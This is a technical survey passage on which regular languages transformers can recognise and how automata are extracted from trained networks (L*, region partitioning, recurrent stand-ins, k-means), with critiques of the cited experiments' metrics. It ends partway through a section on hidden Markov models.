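Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that one type of transformer recognises exactly the languages whose minimal DFA is partially ordered, meaning that the DFA never returns to a state it has left. These transformers have soft attention, no position encodings, numbers drawn from a fixed finite set, and a strict mask, which hides the current position as well as later ones. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) uses the same model and explicitly states a further condition, that a single set of parameters must handle strings of every length.

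Among the test languages, only Ones, First and Tomita 7 meet this requirement. The language without 000 does not, because a 1 leads from q₁ back to q₀. Bhattamishra and colleagues' models scored highly on this language, but those scores cover a limited range of lengths, so they don't conflict with the theorem. Li and Cotterell's trained models generalised perfectly to longer strings only on languages that the theorem allows.

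Henry and colleagues attribute the restriction to the key–value cache, because a transformer can add vectors to it but cannot remove them. They also show how local attention, which covers only a fixed window of recent positions, relaxes the restriction. The resulting machine combines a partially ordered automaton with a memory of the most recent symbols. It can recognize the language of strings without 000, and the hand-built network above works this way. The network's window detects 000, and a two-state partially ordered automaton records whether 000 has ever appeared.

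Henry and colleagues prove that a transformer without local attention has only finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, assuming fixed precision, a strict mask, no position encodings and no layer normalisation. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent if, for any continuation z, the network produces exactly the same output vectors while reading z after u as it does while reading z after v. The classes are the states of a partially ordered Mealy machine, an automaton whose output depends on the last symbol and the state before it.

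The same construction applies to the vectors of any layer, so each layer can produce only finitely many different vectors. Under these conditions, clusters cannot keep splitting forever as one samples more prefixes, but the number of different vectors may be enormous. One of Henry and colleagues' bounds on the longest chain of state changes contains the factor |𝔽|^(d+1), where |𝔽| is the number of representable values and d is the dimension of each attention head. With 32-bit numbers and d = 8, this factor alone is about 10^86.

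Clusters of identical vectors also don't have to match the classes. Two classes can produce the same vector after the same symbol and differ only later, which is the merging that the last layer allows. Conversely, one state of the minimal DFA can contain many classes, because prefixes in the same class must have identical output vectors, which is much stricter than having the same labels.

Fixed precision may be too restrictive as a guide to what transformers learn. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) study the regular languages expressible in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Earlier experiments suggested that transformers generalise to longer strings on these languages and generally fail to on others. Yang and colleagues show that the C-RASP languages are those that a cascade of integer counters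 can recognise, with each counter able to use the results of those before it. They also give an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is one of them, in time polynomial in the size of its syntactic monoid (the set of functions that strings induce on the states of the minimal DFA).

Bounded Dyck languages are in this class, although their automata are not partially ordered. Parity is outside it, and so is the flip-flop, a memory that stores the most recently written value. Yang and colleagues found that transformers generalise very differently on (ab+bbaa)* and (ab+aabb)*, even though the automata for the two languages look similar.

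If transformers do recognise bounded Dyck languages by counting, their states should also get closer together as the input gets longer. The current nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Averaging over n symbols gives depth divided by n, so neighbouring states differ by only 1/n until a later step magnifies the difference. This fits Henry and colleagues' remark that these languages require numerical precision that grows with input length.

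### Testable predictions

These results lead to six predictions, which apply under the conditions given above.

1. In a transformer's last layer, q₀ and q₁ may merge under character prediction, and q₂ may join them under membership prediction. All four states of the language without 000 stay distinct under state prediction. A recurrent network that has learned the language keeps them distinct under all three tasks.
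2. If two long prefixes differ only in their first symbol, the distance between their last-layer vectors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. It need not shrink if they differ in their last symbol.
3. The layer that first separates the states gets deeper by one step for each extra symbol if the network updates the state symbol by symbol, and by one step for each doubling of the length if it composes functions. If the network counts, the layer does not depend on length.
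4. Below that layer, clusters reflect recent symbols or counts. On Parity, prefixes of equal length lie in order of their number of 1s.
5. A layer that encodes functions on states splits the states into a fixed number of clusters, up to 12 for the language without 000, and minimisation rejoins them.
6. In a fixed-precision transformer with a strict mask and no position encodings, the vector for a string of 1s eventually stops changing as the string grows. From that point on, the two states of Parity share a vector and the network must get one of them wrong.

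## Partitioning the final layer of small transformers

Adriaensen and Maene provide direct evidence on several of these predictions. They trained very small transformers on regular languages, divided the space of last-layer vectors into regions, and extracted a Moore machine from each network. They presented the first version of the work, which looks closely at the vectors themselves, at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its internal computations. In a 2025 revision with a new title, they spread the training strings more evenly over the states and used different accuracy measures.

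The two versions number the gridworlds differently, so G₁ in the 2024 version is G₂ in the 2025 version. The names below follow the number of positions, so Grid_2 has two states and Grid_3 has three.

### The models

Every network has one layer. In the 2025 version, the residual stream has 16 dimensions, the MLP block has 64 hidden units, and the attention block has four heads. Position information comes only from rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by a position-dependent angle. For each language, Adriaensen and Maene trained three networks from different random starting weights on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. They tested generalisation on 1,000 strings of 100 symbols, about three times the training length.

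A one-layer transformer has only two residual stream vectors at each position, one before the layer and one after it. The first encodes only the current symbol, so the automaton states could appear only in the second. The study therefore cannot show which layer of a deeper network separates the states.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The extraction relies on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard. L* instead chooses its own strings and asks a teacher about them, which lets it run in time polynomial in the number of states. In a membership query, it asks for the label of one string. It can also propose an automaton in an equivalence query, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton mislabels.

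L* records the answers in an observation table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the label of the string formed by the prefix followed by the continuation. L* adds rows until every one-symbol extension of a listed prefix has the same row as some listed prefix. It adds columns until any two listed prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is appended to both. Each distinct row then becomes a state of the proposed automaton.

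Take a network that predicts membership perfectly for the language without 000. L* starts with only the empty prefix and the empty continuation. The network accepts ε, 0 and 1, so the first proposal has one state and accepts everything. Suppose the teacher returns 000. L* adds the rows 0, 00 and 000, and finds that 0 and 00 have the same label but behave differently after one more 0. It therefore adds the continuation 0 as a column. That leaves ε and 0 with equal rows but different behaviour after a 0, so it adds 00 as well. The table now has four distinct rows:

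| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept | accept | q₀ |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | q₁ |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | q₂ |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | g |

These rows are the four Myhill–Nerode classes, and the columns are the continuations that separate them. Adriaensen and Maene let the entries be arbitrary output labels in order to extract Moore machines.

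State prediction is much easier for L*, because the four states have different labels and the first column already separates them. L* then needs the labels of only nine strings, none longer than four symbols: the empty string and the two one-symbol extensions of each of ε, 0, 00 and 000. If the network labels all nine correctly, the first machine L* proposes is the target. Up to this point, L* has not used any activation vectors.

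### How a conflict splits a region

Membership queries are simple to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are generally intractable. Weiss and colleagues, who devised the method for recurrent networks, answer them by comparing L*'s proposed automaton with a second one whose states are regions of activation space. Each region's transitions are taken from a single sampled vector. A breadth-first search from the empty string explores both automata in parallel to find two kinds of conflict.

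In a classification conflict, the network and the proposal give the same string different labels. The string is a genuine counterexample, so L* revises its proposal.

In a clustering conflict, two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. Because the proposal is minimal, some continuation s distinguishes these states. The algorithm runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the network disagrees with the proposal on either string, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the network gives different outputs for w₁s and w₂s, so the region is too coarse and the algorithm splits it.

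The algorithm makes the split by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side. This boundary separates the new vector from the region's earlier vectors. Each split adds one region, and a decision tree stores the boundaries.

Suppose the four-state proposal in the table is compared with a partition that has only one region. The vectors for ε and 0 both lie in that region, but the proposal puts ε in q₀ and 0 in q₁. Appending 00 to each string distinguishes the two states, because the proposal accepts 00 and rejects 000. The network does the same, so the region is split to separate the vectors for ε and 0.

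A one-state proposal can never cause a clustering conflict. With a single region, the search would check only ε, 0 and 1, find all three accepted, and approve an automaton that accepts every string. Weiss and colleagues guard against this in two ways, and Adriaensen and Maene adopt both. They supply some strings in advance as potential counterexamples (in the 2025 version, all strings of three symbols). They also make the first split much finer than later ones by cutting activation space in two along each of the ten coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which can create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions at once.

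The recurrent networks of Weiss and colleagues had 50 to 500 units per layer, but these transformers have only 16 coordinates in total, so the first split divides the space along most of them. This creates so many regions that each can easily contain vectors from only one state, which is a much weaker property than each state forming one compact cluster.

With a transformer, the search must also run the model on each whole extended string, whereas with a recurrent network it can extend a string from its stored vector alone. Adriaensen and Maene argue that a recurrent stand-in is unnecessary because a transformer computes the generalised transition function, which maps a whole string to a state.

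The change has a drawback that they do not discuss. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can give the same final vector to two prefixes that it treats differently later, as the hand-built network for the language without 000 does. No classifier could then separate the two prefixes, and the search would presumably keep running into the same conflict until time ran out.

### Target machines under state prediction

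The 2025 version reports accuracy on the last ten positions of the 100-symbol test strings and the average correct length, which is the number of positions before the network's first mistake. The maximum length is 101 because the start symbol counts as a position. All figures are averages over three networks. Extraction had a 30-second time limit.

| Language | Accuracy, last ten positions | Average correct length | Runs that gave the target machine |
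|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| First | 0.650 | 59.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Grid_2 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid_3 | 0.950 | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Bounded Dyck, D_1 | 0.996 | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Bounded Dyck, D_2 | 1.000 | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 0.458 | 17.1 | 2 of 3 |

For five of the seven languages, the method recovered the correct automaton every time, usually in about a fifth of a second. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the extracted automata are small and faithful when the transformer has learned its language, but that when the transformer generalises badly, the method runs until the time limit and returns a large automaton.

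High accuracy on the last ten positions can be misleading. On D_2 the networks were perfect there, yet made their first mistake after 45 positions on average. Most strings had probably reached the garbage state long before position 90, so the final positions test little besides that state. For First, at least two of the three networks must have made mistakes at this length, because two perfect networks would have raised the average above 0.650. The text attributes the low average to only one network, which failed to learn the language well.

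The agreement between machine and network adds little information in these runs, because if the extracted machine equals the target, its agreement with the network is the same as the network's accuracy.

Training on state labels also makes separation in the last layer almost inevitable. A single affine map turns the final vector into label scores, so a network that predicts every state correctly must have flat boundaries between the states. Successful extraction under this task is therefore no evidence that a transformer would separate its states without being trained to predict them.

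### A correct Parity machine from a failing network

Parity has only two states, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The transformers scored 0.458 on the last ten positions of the test strings, yet two of the three runs returned the correct two-state machine, after 0.24 and 0.12 seconds. The average agreement between the extracted machines and the networks was 0.496.

The breadth-first search explains this. L* needs only five strings to propose the Parity machine: ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11. Over a binary alphabet, a search that visits R regions checks at most 2R + 1 strings, none longer than R symbols. With one region for each parity, the search would check the same five strings. The aggressive first split can create more regions, which can lead to longer strings, but the search still stops as soon as it reaches no new regions.

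The networks were right for about 17 positions on average. If the search stops before it reaches a string that the network gets wrong, it accepts a machine that matches the network on short strings but is useless for describing its behaviour at length 100. In the third run the extraction timed out, probably because the search found errors and L* tried to build a machine that reproduced them.

The 2024 results show the same pattern for strings of 0s whose length is divisible by 2 or 3. All six runs returned the target machine, although the F1 scores for agreement with the networks at length 100 were only 0.638 and 0.537. F1 combines how often a predicted label is right with how often the network predicts that label where it belongs.

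Weiss and colleagues warn that an accepted proposal does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent. An easy remedy is to test random strings too. *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) describes a method by Mayr and Yovine that answers equivalence queries by random sampling alone, without using the network's vectors. A few random strings of 100 symbols would almost certainly have produced counterexamples for the Parity networks. These might not have led to a better automaton, however, because Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the proposed automaton much larger without improving it much.

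### Training only on valid strings

Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers on character prediction using only strings in the language, as Bhattamishra and colleagues had done. This training never covers a garbage state. If the target automaton has no garbage state, every short string is a prefix of some valid string, so the training also covers rejecting states.

The 2024 results follow that division closely. For Ones, First and D_1, every extracted machine was missing one state of the target, the garbage state. Two of the three D_2 networks also gave a machine with one state too few. The third gave a machine of the right size, but with a duplicate of the last state in place of the garbage state. For the two modulo-length languages, which have no garbage state in this setting, all six runs produced the target. On Parity, two runs produced the target and one timed out.

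The machine extracted for D_1 lacks the garbage state. D_1 consists of repetitions of 01, so a second 0 in a row should lead to the garbage state, but it leaves the extracted machine in the same state. The network therefore treats 001 as a complete string, although no continuation could make it valid. The extracted machine is Grid_2 with output labels, and its state depends only on the last symbol. On valid strings, this rule gives the same answers as the full automaton, so training never penalises it.

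The usual score, sequence accuracy, does not reveal the problem because it excludes all outputs after the first symbol the network marks as invalid. On random strings of 100 symbols, the D_1 networks had perfect sequence accuracy, but their F1 score on the labels at all positions was 0.045, barely above the 0.023 of a baseline that marks every symbol as valid. The extracted two-state machine described the networks far better, with an agreement of 1.000 at this length.

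This matters when measuring merged states. In the D_1 networks, 00 shares a state with 0, although the minimal DFA puts them in different states. The network treats the two prefixes alike after every continuation that the extracted machine describes correctly, so there is no difference for a better clustering to find. A purity score based on the minimal DFA would still count this as a merge, and might wrongly suggest a poor choice of layer or number of clusters, because it compares the clusters with an automaton that the network never learned.

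### Directions within a state

The 2024 version also examines the vectors without using the partition. Layer normalisation gives all final vectors the same length, so only their direction can differ. Each output label has a direction that maximises its probability. With two labels these directions are opposite, and with three they lie in a plane.

To test whether prefixes that reach the same state have vectors pointing in the same direction, Adriaensen and Maene took the shortest prefix that reaches the state and made many longer ones by appending strings that lead from the state back to itself. For Ones, these strings had up to 100 symbols. They then averaged the vectors' directions and computed each vector's cosine similarity to that average (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). For each language, they used the network trained on state prediction that generalised best.

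| Language | Mean cosine similarity within each state |
|---|---|
| Ones | 0.960 (accepting), 0.990 (garbage) |
| First | over 0.999 for both states after the first symbol |
| Grid_2 | about 0.999 for both states |
| Grid_3 | 0.980, 0.977, 0.960 |
| Bounded Dyck, D_1 | 0.774, 0.845, 0.992 (garbage) |
| Bounded Dyck, D_2 | 0.905, 0.890, 0.911, 0.991 (garbage) |

These numbers show that for Ones, First and the gridworlds, the vectors of one state point in a common direction, even when the prefixes differ greatly in length. The extraction does not show this, because state labels only require the vectors of different states to fall on different sides of a boundary. At least in these simple cases, the last layer discards most of the differences between prefixes that share a state.

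States can have high internal similarity without forming separate clusters. In the network for First, the average directions of all three states were very similar. Most of each vector was perpendicular to the plane of the output directions, and only a small component in that plane distinguished the states. Whether k-means would separate them depends on the size of that difference relative to the spread within each state. The 2024 figures also lack an untrained control, which would show how much of the similarity is due to training.

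The two bounded Dyck languages show another problem with the measure. In the D_1 network, prefixes in the two non-garbage states pointed in the right directions up to about ten symbols, but longer ones pointed in the garbage state's direction. The averages of 0.774 and 0.845 therefore mix correct short prefixes with misclassified long ones. The D_2 network also confused its other states with the garbage state except at early positions, yet its similarities were higher, around 0.9. The average can be high when many long prefixes point in the same wrong direction.

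For the modulo-length languages, the vectors in each state shared a direction only at lengths that occurred in training. For Parity, Adriaensen and Maene found no common direction. As the strings grew longer, the vectors became almost perpendicular to the line between "even" and "odd", so the network no longer distinguished the two states. The Parity networks had not mastered the task even on their training data, where their F1 score averaged 0.802, so the result does not show how a successful network would represent Parity.

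### One symbol against many

The string 011…1 is a hard case for both Ones and First. Its initial 0 sends each automaton to the garbage state permanently, but the string differs only in that symbol from 111…1, which is in both languages. The Ones network confused the garbage state with the accepting state from position 54 onwards, and the First network made the corresponding mistake from position 132. Both failures occur beyond the training length of 32 and are consistent with Hahn's bound, which limits the influence of one early symbol on a long string. For this experiment, Adriaensen and Maene report output probabilities, not distances between the two prefixes' vectors, so it does not test whether the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

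Random test strings hide this weakness. The Ones networks scored 1.000 even at length 1,000, because a random string that contains one 0 nearly always contains many more, and each further 0 helps the network recognise the garbage state.

The Grid_2 network failed on a long run of 0s followed by a single 1. Adriaensen and Maene give the same explanation, that attention becomes saturated and the symbol that matters can no longer change the output enough. But the deciding symbol here is the last one, a case Hahn's bound does not cover. The residual stream carries the current symbol directly to the output, so a one-layer transformer could in principle identify this state correctly at any length. The failure therefore comes from the solution that training found, not from the architecture.

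### Reset sequences

In the 2024 version, Adriaensen and Maene use reset sequences to explain why some languages give such uniform directions and others do not. A string s is a reset sequence for state r if it sends the automaton to r from every state, that is, if δ̂(q, s) = r for all states q, where δ̂ is the generalised transition function. In Grid_3, 00 leads to one end of the line and 11 to the other from any state. After either string, the network can determine the state without using the input that came before it.

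They hypothesise that a one-layer transformer generalises to longer strings if a finite number of symbols determines the state. A reset sequence is one way to meet this condition. In Ones, a 0 anywhere in the string determines the state, and in First, the first symbol does.

The attention patterns fit this account. Two heads of the Ones network attended strongly to 0s wherever they occurred, and one head of the First network attended almost only to the first position. In the Grid_2 network, all four heads focused on the current symbol. The Grid_3 network had one head each for the current symbol and the two before it. On 0101…01, which contains neither 00 nor 11, this network confused two states before position 40. The string is difficult because the same alternating sequence returns the automaton to its starting position whether it starts at one end of the line or in the middle, so only earlier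 symbols distinguish the two cases.

Liu and colleagues had proved that two layers suffice for gridworlds of any size. The 2024 version presents success with one layer as empirical evidence for a tighter bound. That evidence covers only gridworlds with two and three positions, and the Grid_2 and Grid_3 networks both fail on some longer strings, so it does not show that one layer suffices in the sense that Liu and colleagues proved for two.

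For the bounded Dyck languages, only the garbage state has reset sequences, and it is also the only state that the networks represented well. But in any automaton with a garbage state, reset sequences can lead only to that state, because a string that starts there also ends there. The observation therefore does not distinguish the effect of reset sequences from other effects of having a garbage state.

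One such effect is that the training data contains few long valid prefixes. If both symbols are equally likely, half of the D_1 strings still outside the garbage state enter it at each step. Out of 10,000 training strings, about ten remain outside it after ten symbols, and probably none after twenty. The D_1 network's vectors went wrong at about ten symbols, where these examples ran out. Adriaensen and Maene mention this imbalance as a possible explanation for the early failures on D_2, such as the one at position 13 of an alternating string. The 2025 version partly remedies the imbalance by sampling more evenly. Its average correct length for D_1 is much higher, at 88, but most of its test strings also enter the garbage state eventually, so this figure does not measure how well the networks handle long valid prefixes.

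Later work suggests that the hypothesis does not extend to transformers in general. Yang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on state prediction for 125 regular languages, and tried up to 12 layers where the smaller networks did not fit the data. On the languages that their theory classes as learnable, which include every bounded Dyck language, networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols kept near-perfect accuracy on strings of up to 500. So states without reset sequences need not prevent generalisation. These results come from the best of several successful runs per language and from networks without position encodings, so they do not refute a claim about one-layer networks with rotary encodings.

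Reset sequences don't guarantee success either. The language of strings over {a, b} that end in b has the same two-state automaton as Grid_2, and every symbol is a reset sequence. If we add a neutral symbol e that leaves the state unchanged, a and b still reset the automaton, but a long run of e's may follow the last of them. Yang and colleagues note that transformers have difficulty generalising to longer strings on this version. Their own networks had to predict the state at a separator after each symbol, so that they could not copy it from the current input. The good results for Grid_2 probably depend on how close the resetting symbol is, not only on whether one exists.

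### States that share a label

The prediction that the last layer may merge states applies to states with the same output label. In state prediction, no two states share a label, and in the character prediction experiment, almost every language has a separate label for each state. The exception is the language of strings of 0s whose length is divisible by three. Its minimal DFA has three states, but the two non-accepting states share a label because the only valid next symbol in both is 0.

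All three extractions for this language returned the full three-state machine. L* could distinguish the two states by the network's outputs after a further 0. The search also found no unresolved conflict, so no region it visited contained prefixes from both states. At short lengths, then, the last layer gave the two states different vectors, although it could have given them identical ones.

This is weak evidence against merging, because rotary encodings make the vectors depend on length and a partition with up to 1,024 regions can separate vectors that are very close together. A k-means clustering of the same layer might still have put the two states in one cluster, but the extraction results don't include the distances needed to check this.

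Membership prediction would be a stronger test because more states share a label in that task. Adriaensen and Maene left it to future work in the 2024 version and expected it might be harder for this reason.

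## Extraction through a recurrent network trained to copy the transformer

Weiss and colleagues designed their extraction method for recurrent networks, which carry a state vector from one symbol to the next. Adriaensen and Maene applied it directly to a transformer's last layer. Zhang and colleagues, working at about the same time, held that a transformer has no state the method could use, so they trained a recurrent network to copy the transformer and extracted a DFA from the copy.

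### Matching labels and vectors

Zhang and colleagues' BERT-style encoder computes one label per string from the last-layer vector at the string's classification token. They treat this vector as the state that the string leads to. They then train a recurrent network to reproduce both the label and the vector, and run L* with the recurrent network as its teacher.

Write T(w) and R(w) for the outputs of the transformer and the recurrent network on a string w, and h_T(w) and h_R(w) for their vectors. In outline, the two losses are

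label loss = average over w of ℓ(R(w), T(w)),

vector loss = average over w of d(h_R(w), h_T(w)),

where ℓ penalises a difference between outputs and d grows with the distance between vectors.

L* builds its automaton from labels alone, and here the copy supplies all the labels, so the label loss ties the DFA's behaviour to the transformer's. With only that loss, the copy could arrange its vectors in any way that gives the right outputs. The vector loss restricts the arrangement. If the copy's vector and the transformer's vector nearly coincide for every string, a region of the copy's space is also roughly a region of the transformer's.

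The two aims can conflict. For example, in the language of strings that do not contain 000, the encoder's classification vector could depend only on the label, with value a for every accepted string and r for every rejected one. The architecture allows this because the encoder uses the last-layer vector only to compute the label. The recurrent network's update function g would then have to satisfy g(a, 0) = a to match the encoder on ε and 0, and g(a, 0) = r to match it on 00 and 000, which is impossible.

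If the matched vector is the copy's whole state, at least one of the losses must then stay above zero. An LSTM can avoid this if the vector loss covers only the first of its two vectors, because it can count trailing zeros in the second, its memory cell. Its full state then separates q₀, q₁ and q₂ although the encoder's vector does not. A recurrent network has to separate the states to label every string correctly, so finding them in the copy is no evidence that the transformer's vectors separate them too.

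### Agreement by language

The main measure is the share of test strings on which the extracted DFA and the transformer give the same label.

| Language | Agreement between DFA and transformer |
|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 1.0 |
| Parity | 0.996 |
| Tomita 3 | 0.973 |
| Tomita 5, Tomita 6, Mod 3 and Mod 5 | about 0.69 to 0.76 |

The four Tomita languages with perfect agreement are the same four that Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal's transformers learned well in 2020. All the languages in the bottom row require counting modulo some number. Parity does too, so its high score is surprising.

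Whether a score of 0.7 is good depends on the test strings. About one in three long random strings belongs to Tomita 6, and about one in four belongs to Tomita 5 if even and odd lengths are equally common. A one-state DFA that rejects everything would therefore agree with a perfect transformer on about 67% of such strings for Tomita 6 and 75% for Tomita 5. If the test set had equal shares of accepted and rejected strings, this DFA would agree on only half, and a score of 0.7 would mean that the extracted DFA had captured part of the transformer's behaviour. The perfect scores need a similar check, since hardly any long random strings belong to Tomita 1, 2 or 7.

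When Zhang and colleagues repeated the extraction without vector matching, agreement on Tomita 6 fell from 0.760 to 0.510. This suggests that the classification vectors contained more information than the label, because otherwise copying them should have added little. Tomita 6 has two rejecting states, and vectors that distinguished them would have given the recurrent network the information that the labels leave out. That would be evidence that the last layer does not completely merge states with the same label.

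The improvement could have other explanations, however. A vector per string gives a recurrent network much more to learn from than a single label does. The vectors might encode, for example, the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s, which would help the copy without grouping strings by state. Clustering the encoder's own vectors would be a more direct test.

### A faithful DFA from a failed copy

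On Parity, the DFA that L* extracted from the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of the strings, but the recurrent network itself agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%.

With two possible labels, the DFA and the copy differ on a string exactly when only one of them differs from the transformer. The DFA differs from the transformer on about 0.4% of strings and the copy on about 50.1%. If both scores come from the same strings, the DFA and the copy must differ on between 49.7% and 50.5% of them. The DFA would then predict the copy it was extracted from no better than random guessing, despite predicting the transformer almost perfectly.

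A likely explanation is that L* stopped early, as it probably did with Adriaensen and Maene's Parity networks. If the copy labelled the shortest strings correctly and failed only on longer ones, L* would propose the right machine at once, and the search could finish before reaching any of the copy's mistakes.

If this is right, the high score on Parity is weak evidence that the recurrent network copied the transformer well. It shows that the transformer had learned Parity on the test strings, and that the smallest machine consistent with a few short labels was the correct one. Tomita 3 and Tomita 6 show the same pattern to a smaller degree, with the DFA closer to the transformer than the copy is, which makes a misprint in the results a less likely explanation. Agreement between the transformer and the DFA is therefore not enough to validate the procedure. Validation also requires measuring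 agreement between the transformer and the copy, and between the copy and the DFA, preferably by string length.

### Where thirty states come from

Some of the extracted automata had about 30 states, although the target had fewer than 10. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the transformer had memorised strings without learning the rule. The extra states could also come from the copying step or from L*.

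L* separates two prefixes only if its teacher labels them differently after the same continuation, so each of the 30 states reflects a difference in the labels that L* received. The DFAs it proposes therefore never have more states than the minimal DFA for the teacher's language, a property that *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) also uses for its extension of L*.

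But those labels came from the copy, and the copies were not accurate enough for us to attribute their behaviour to the transformer. On Tomita 6, the copy agreed with the transformer even less often than the DFA did, so it labelled more than 24% of the test strings differently from the transformer. Such mistakes can create states unrelated to what the transformer memorised.

The number of states also depends on how thoroughly one searches for counterexamples. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, extracted an eight-state DFA with 100% accuracy from one recurrent network, and then used a stronger search to extract a ten-state DFA from the same network. They extracted an 18-state DFA from another network that made almost no errors on the test set, but a stronger search found many counterexamples and the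 automaton grew substantially. They suspect that this network had learned a regular language but did not generalise correctly to every string.

*DeepDFA* (2024) presents a model that turns into a DFA during training, so there is no separate extraction step. The automata it learned were closer in size to the target than those extracted from a trained recurrent network. This gives some further reason to suspect the recurrent route, since extraction from a recurrent network can produce surplus states even when no transformer is involved.

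However, Adriaensen and Maene obtained large automata directly from transformers. They attribute the size to L*'s intolerance of noise, and found that these automata matched the transformers slightly better than the target automata did. So a transformer's own errors can produce extra states, and some of Zhang and colleagues' surplus states may well have come from the transformer.

Even then, memorisation would be only one possible cause. Extra states show that a network departs from the target language, which it could also do by counting inaccurately. Thirty states are also too few to store many individual strings. Over a binary alphabet, a tree with one state per string needs 31 states to cover all strings of up to four symbols.

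Comparing how often the 30-state DFA and the target DFA agree with the transformer would help to separate the explanations. The target DFA's agreement is the transformer's accuracy. If the 30-state DFA agrees more often than the target does, at least some of its extra states describe the transformer, but if it agrees less often, the extra states have made the description worse. For the languages with agreement of 0.69 to 0.76, the description would be worse for any transformer with an accuracy above 0.76.

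One can also check the states individually. L* separates two prefixes because the copy labelled two particular strings differently. Running the transformer on both strings shows whether it makes the same distinction. Thirty states give only 435 pairs, so this takes very little computation.

### Does a transformer need a recurrent stand-in?

Adriaensen and Maene argue that the copy is redundant, because a transformer that recognises a regular language already maps each whole string to a state. They also object that the method divides up the copy's activation space, so the DFA's states correspond to regions of that space rather than the transformer's.

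The disagreement is partly about the word "state". For Zhang and colleagues, a state is something a network carries forward and updates, and a transformer has no single vector of this kind. Adriaensen and Maene require only a vector that the string determines and the output depends on, which a transformer clearly has.

The first objection is correct for L*'s membership queries, because the transformer can label any string itself. It is less convincing for the search that uses activation vectors. A transformer can give two prefixes the same vector at the last position and still treat them differently later, as the hand-built network for the language without 000 does. A recurrent copy with the right labels would have to give such prefixes different states, so the search could use those states to tell them apart.

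This advantage makes the second objection more serious. The copy may separate two prefixes because it is recurrent, in which case the separation is not evidence about the transformer's vectors. Vector matching partly answers this objection, and one could measure how well by checking, for each test string, whether the transformer's vector falls in the same region as the copy's. Frequent mismatches would mean that the regions describe only the copy.

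Some extraction methods require a recurrent update. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides one as the baseline for a contest on extracting simpler models from trained networks. It clusters a recurrent network's hidden states, then sets the network to each cluster's centre and feeds it one symbol to find the next state. A transformer cannot start from a cluster centre, because its next vector depends on the earlier symbols. L* does not need a recurrent update, because all its queries are whole strings.

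### Extraction without a copy

A year before Zhang and colleagues' paper, the same competition had shown that a copy is not always necessary. One of its tasks used a transformer with a single block, six attention heads and 12-dimensional vectors, trained on a language over 64 symbols. Like Zhang and colleagues' encoder, it was a BERT-type model that computed its label from a classification token. Muškardin and colleagues ran automata learning on it using only its inputs and outputs, and obtained a two-state DFA. Eyraud and colleagues report that this DFA and the models from two other teams made no errors on the task's test set. A two-state DFA is easy to learn, however, so this result does not show that direct extraction would work on languages like Tomita 6.

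Later work by Bhattamishra and colleagues extracts DFAs from transformer language models, again without a recurrent copy, and covers harder languages, including the Tomita languages, Parity and bounded Dyck. Because a language model predicts next symbols instead of labelling strings, they first fix a rule for which next symbols count as allowed, such as the k most probable. A string belongs to the model's language if the rule allows every symbol in it and allows it to end where it does. Their version of L* can also have the model complete a given prefix, and it uses disagreements about allowed next symbols to find new states.

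Across 11 regular languages, a modest number of example strings was usually enough to recover the target automaton or the automaton for the strings the model actually generates. The models for Parity and Tomita 5 were imperfect, and the extracted DFAs helped identify strings on which the model and the target language differ. Because L* queried the transformer directly, there is no copying error.

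These black-box methods avoid aligning a DFA with the wrong network only because they do not use activation vectors. They can show which prefixes a transformer treats differently, but not whether any layer places those prefixes in separate clusters.

The stand-in can also be built like a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes how small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages can be rewritten as short programs. The method applies to transformers that generalise to longer inputs, and the programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, a programming language modelled on the transformer architecture. These programs need not update a state symbol by symbol, so the translation does not impose a recurrent state on a network that has none.

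## k-means clusters tested against known hidden states

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing for Transformer State Dynamics*, Abdullah X (2026) ran plain k-means on the vectors of small transformers trained on data from four-state hidden Markov models, whose hidden states were known. Neither Adriaensen and Maene nor Zhang and colleagues ran plain k-means on a transformer's own vectors. Because these models are not deterministic automata, even an observer who knows the whole process cannot always identify the current state from the symbols seen so far, only how likely each state is.

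### Hidden states and visible symbols

A hidden Markov model moves between its states at random and emits one visible symbol from each state it visits. A matrix T gives the probability T_ij that state j follows state i, and a matrix E gives the probability E_iv that state i emits symbol v. Unlike in a DFA, the next state does not depend on the symbol, which only gives evidence about the current state.

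An optimal observer keeps a belief b_t, which lists the probability of each state given the symbols so far. The probabilities of the next symbol are then b_t T E. Beliefs vary continuously, and *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on such data learn to encode them. k-means may therefore have to divide a continuous cloud, which may not contain four separate groups, into four clusters.

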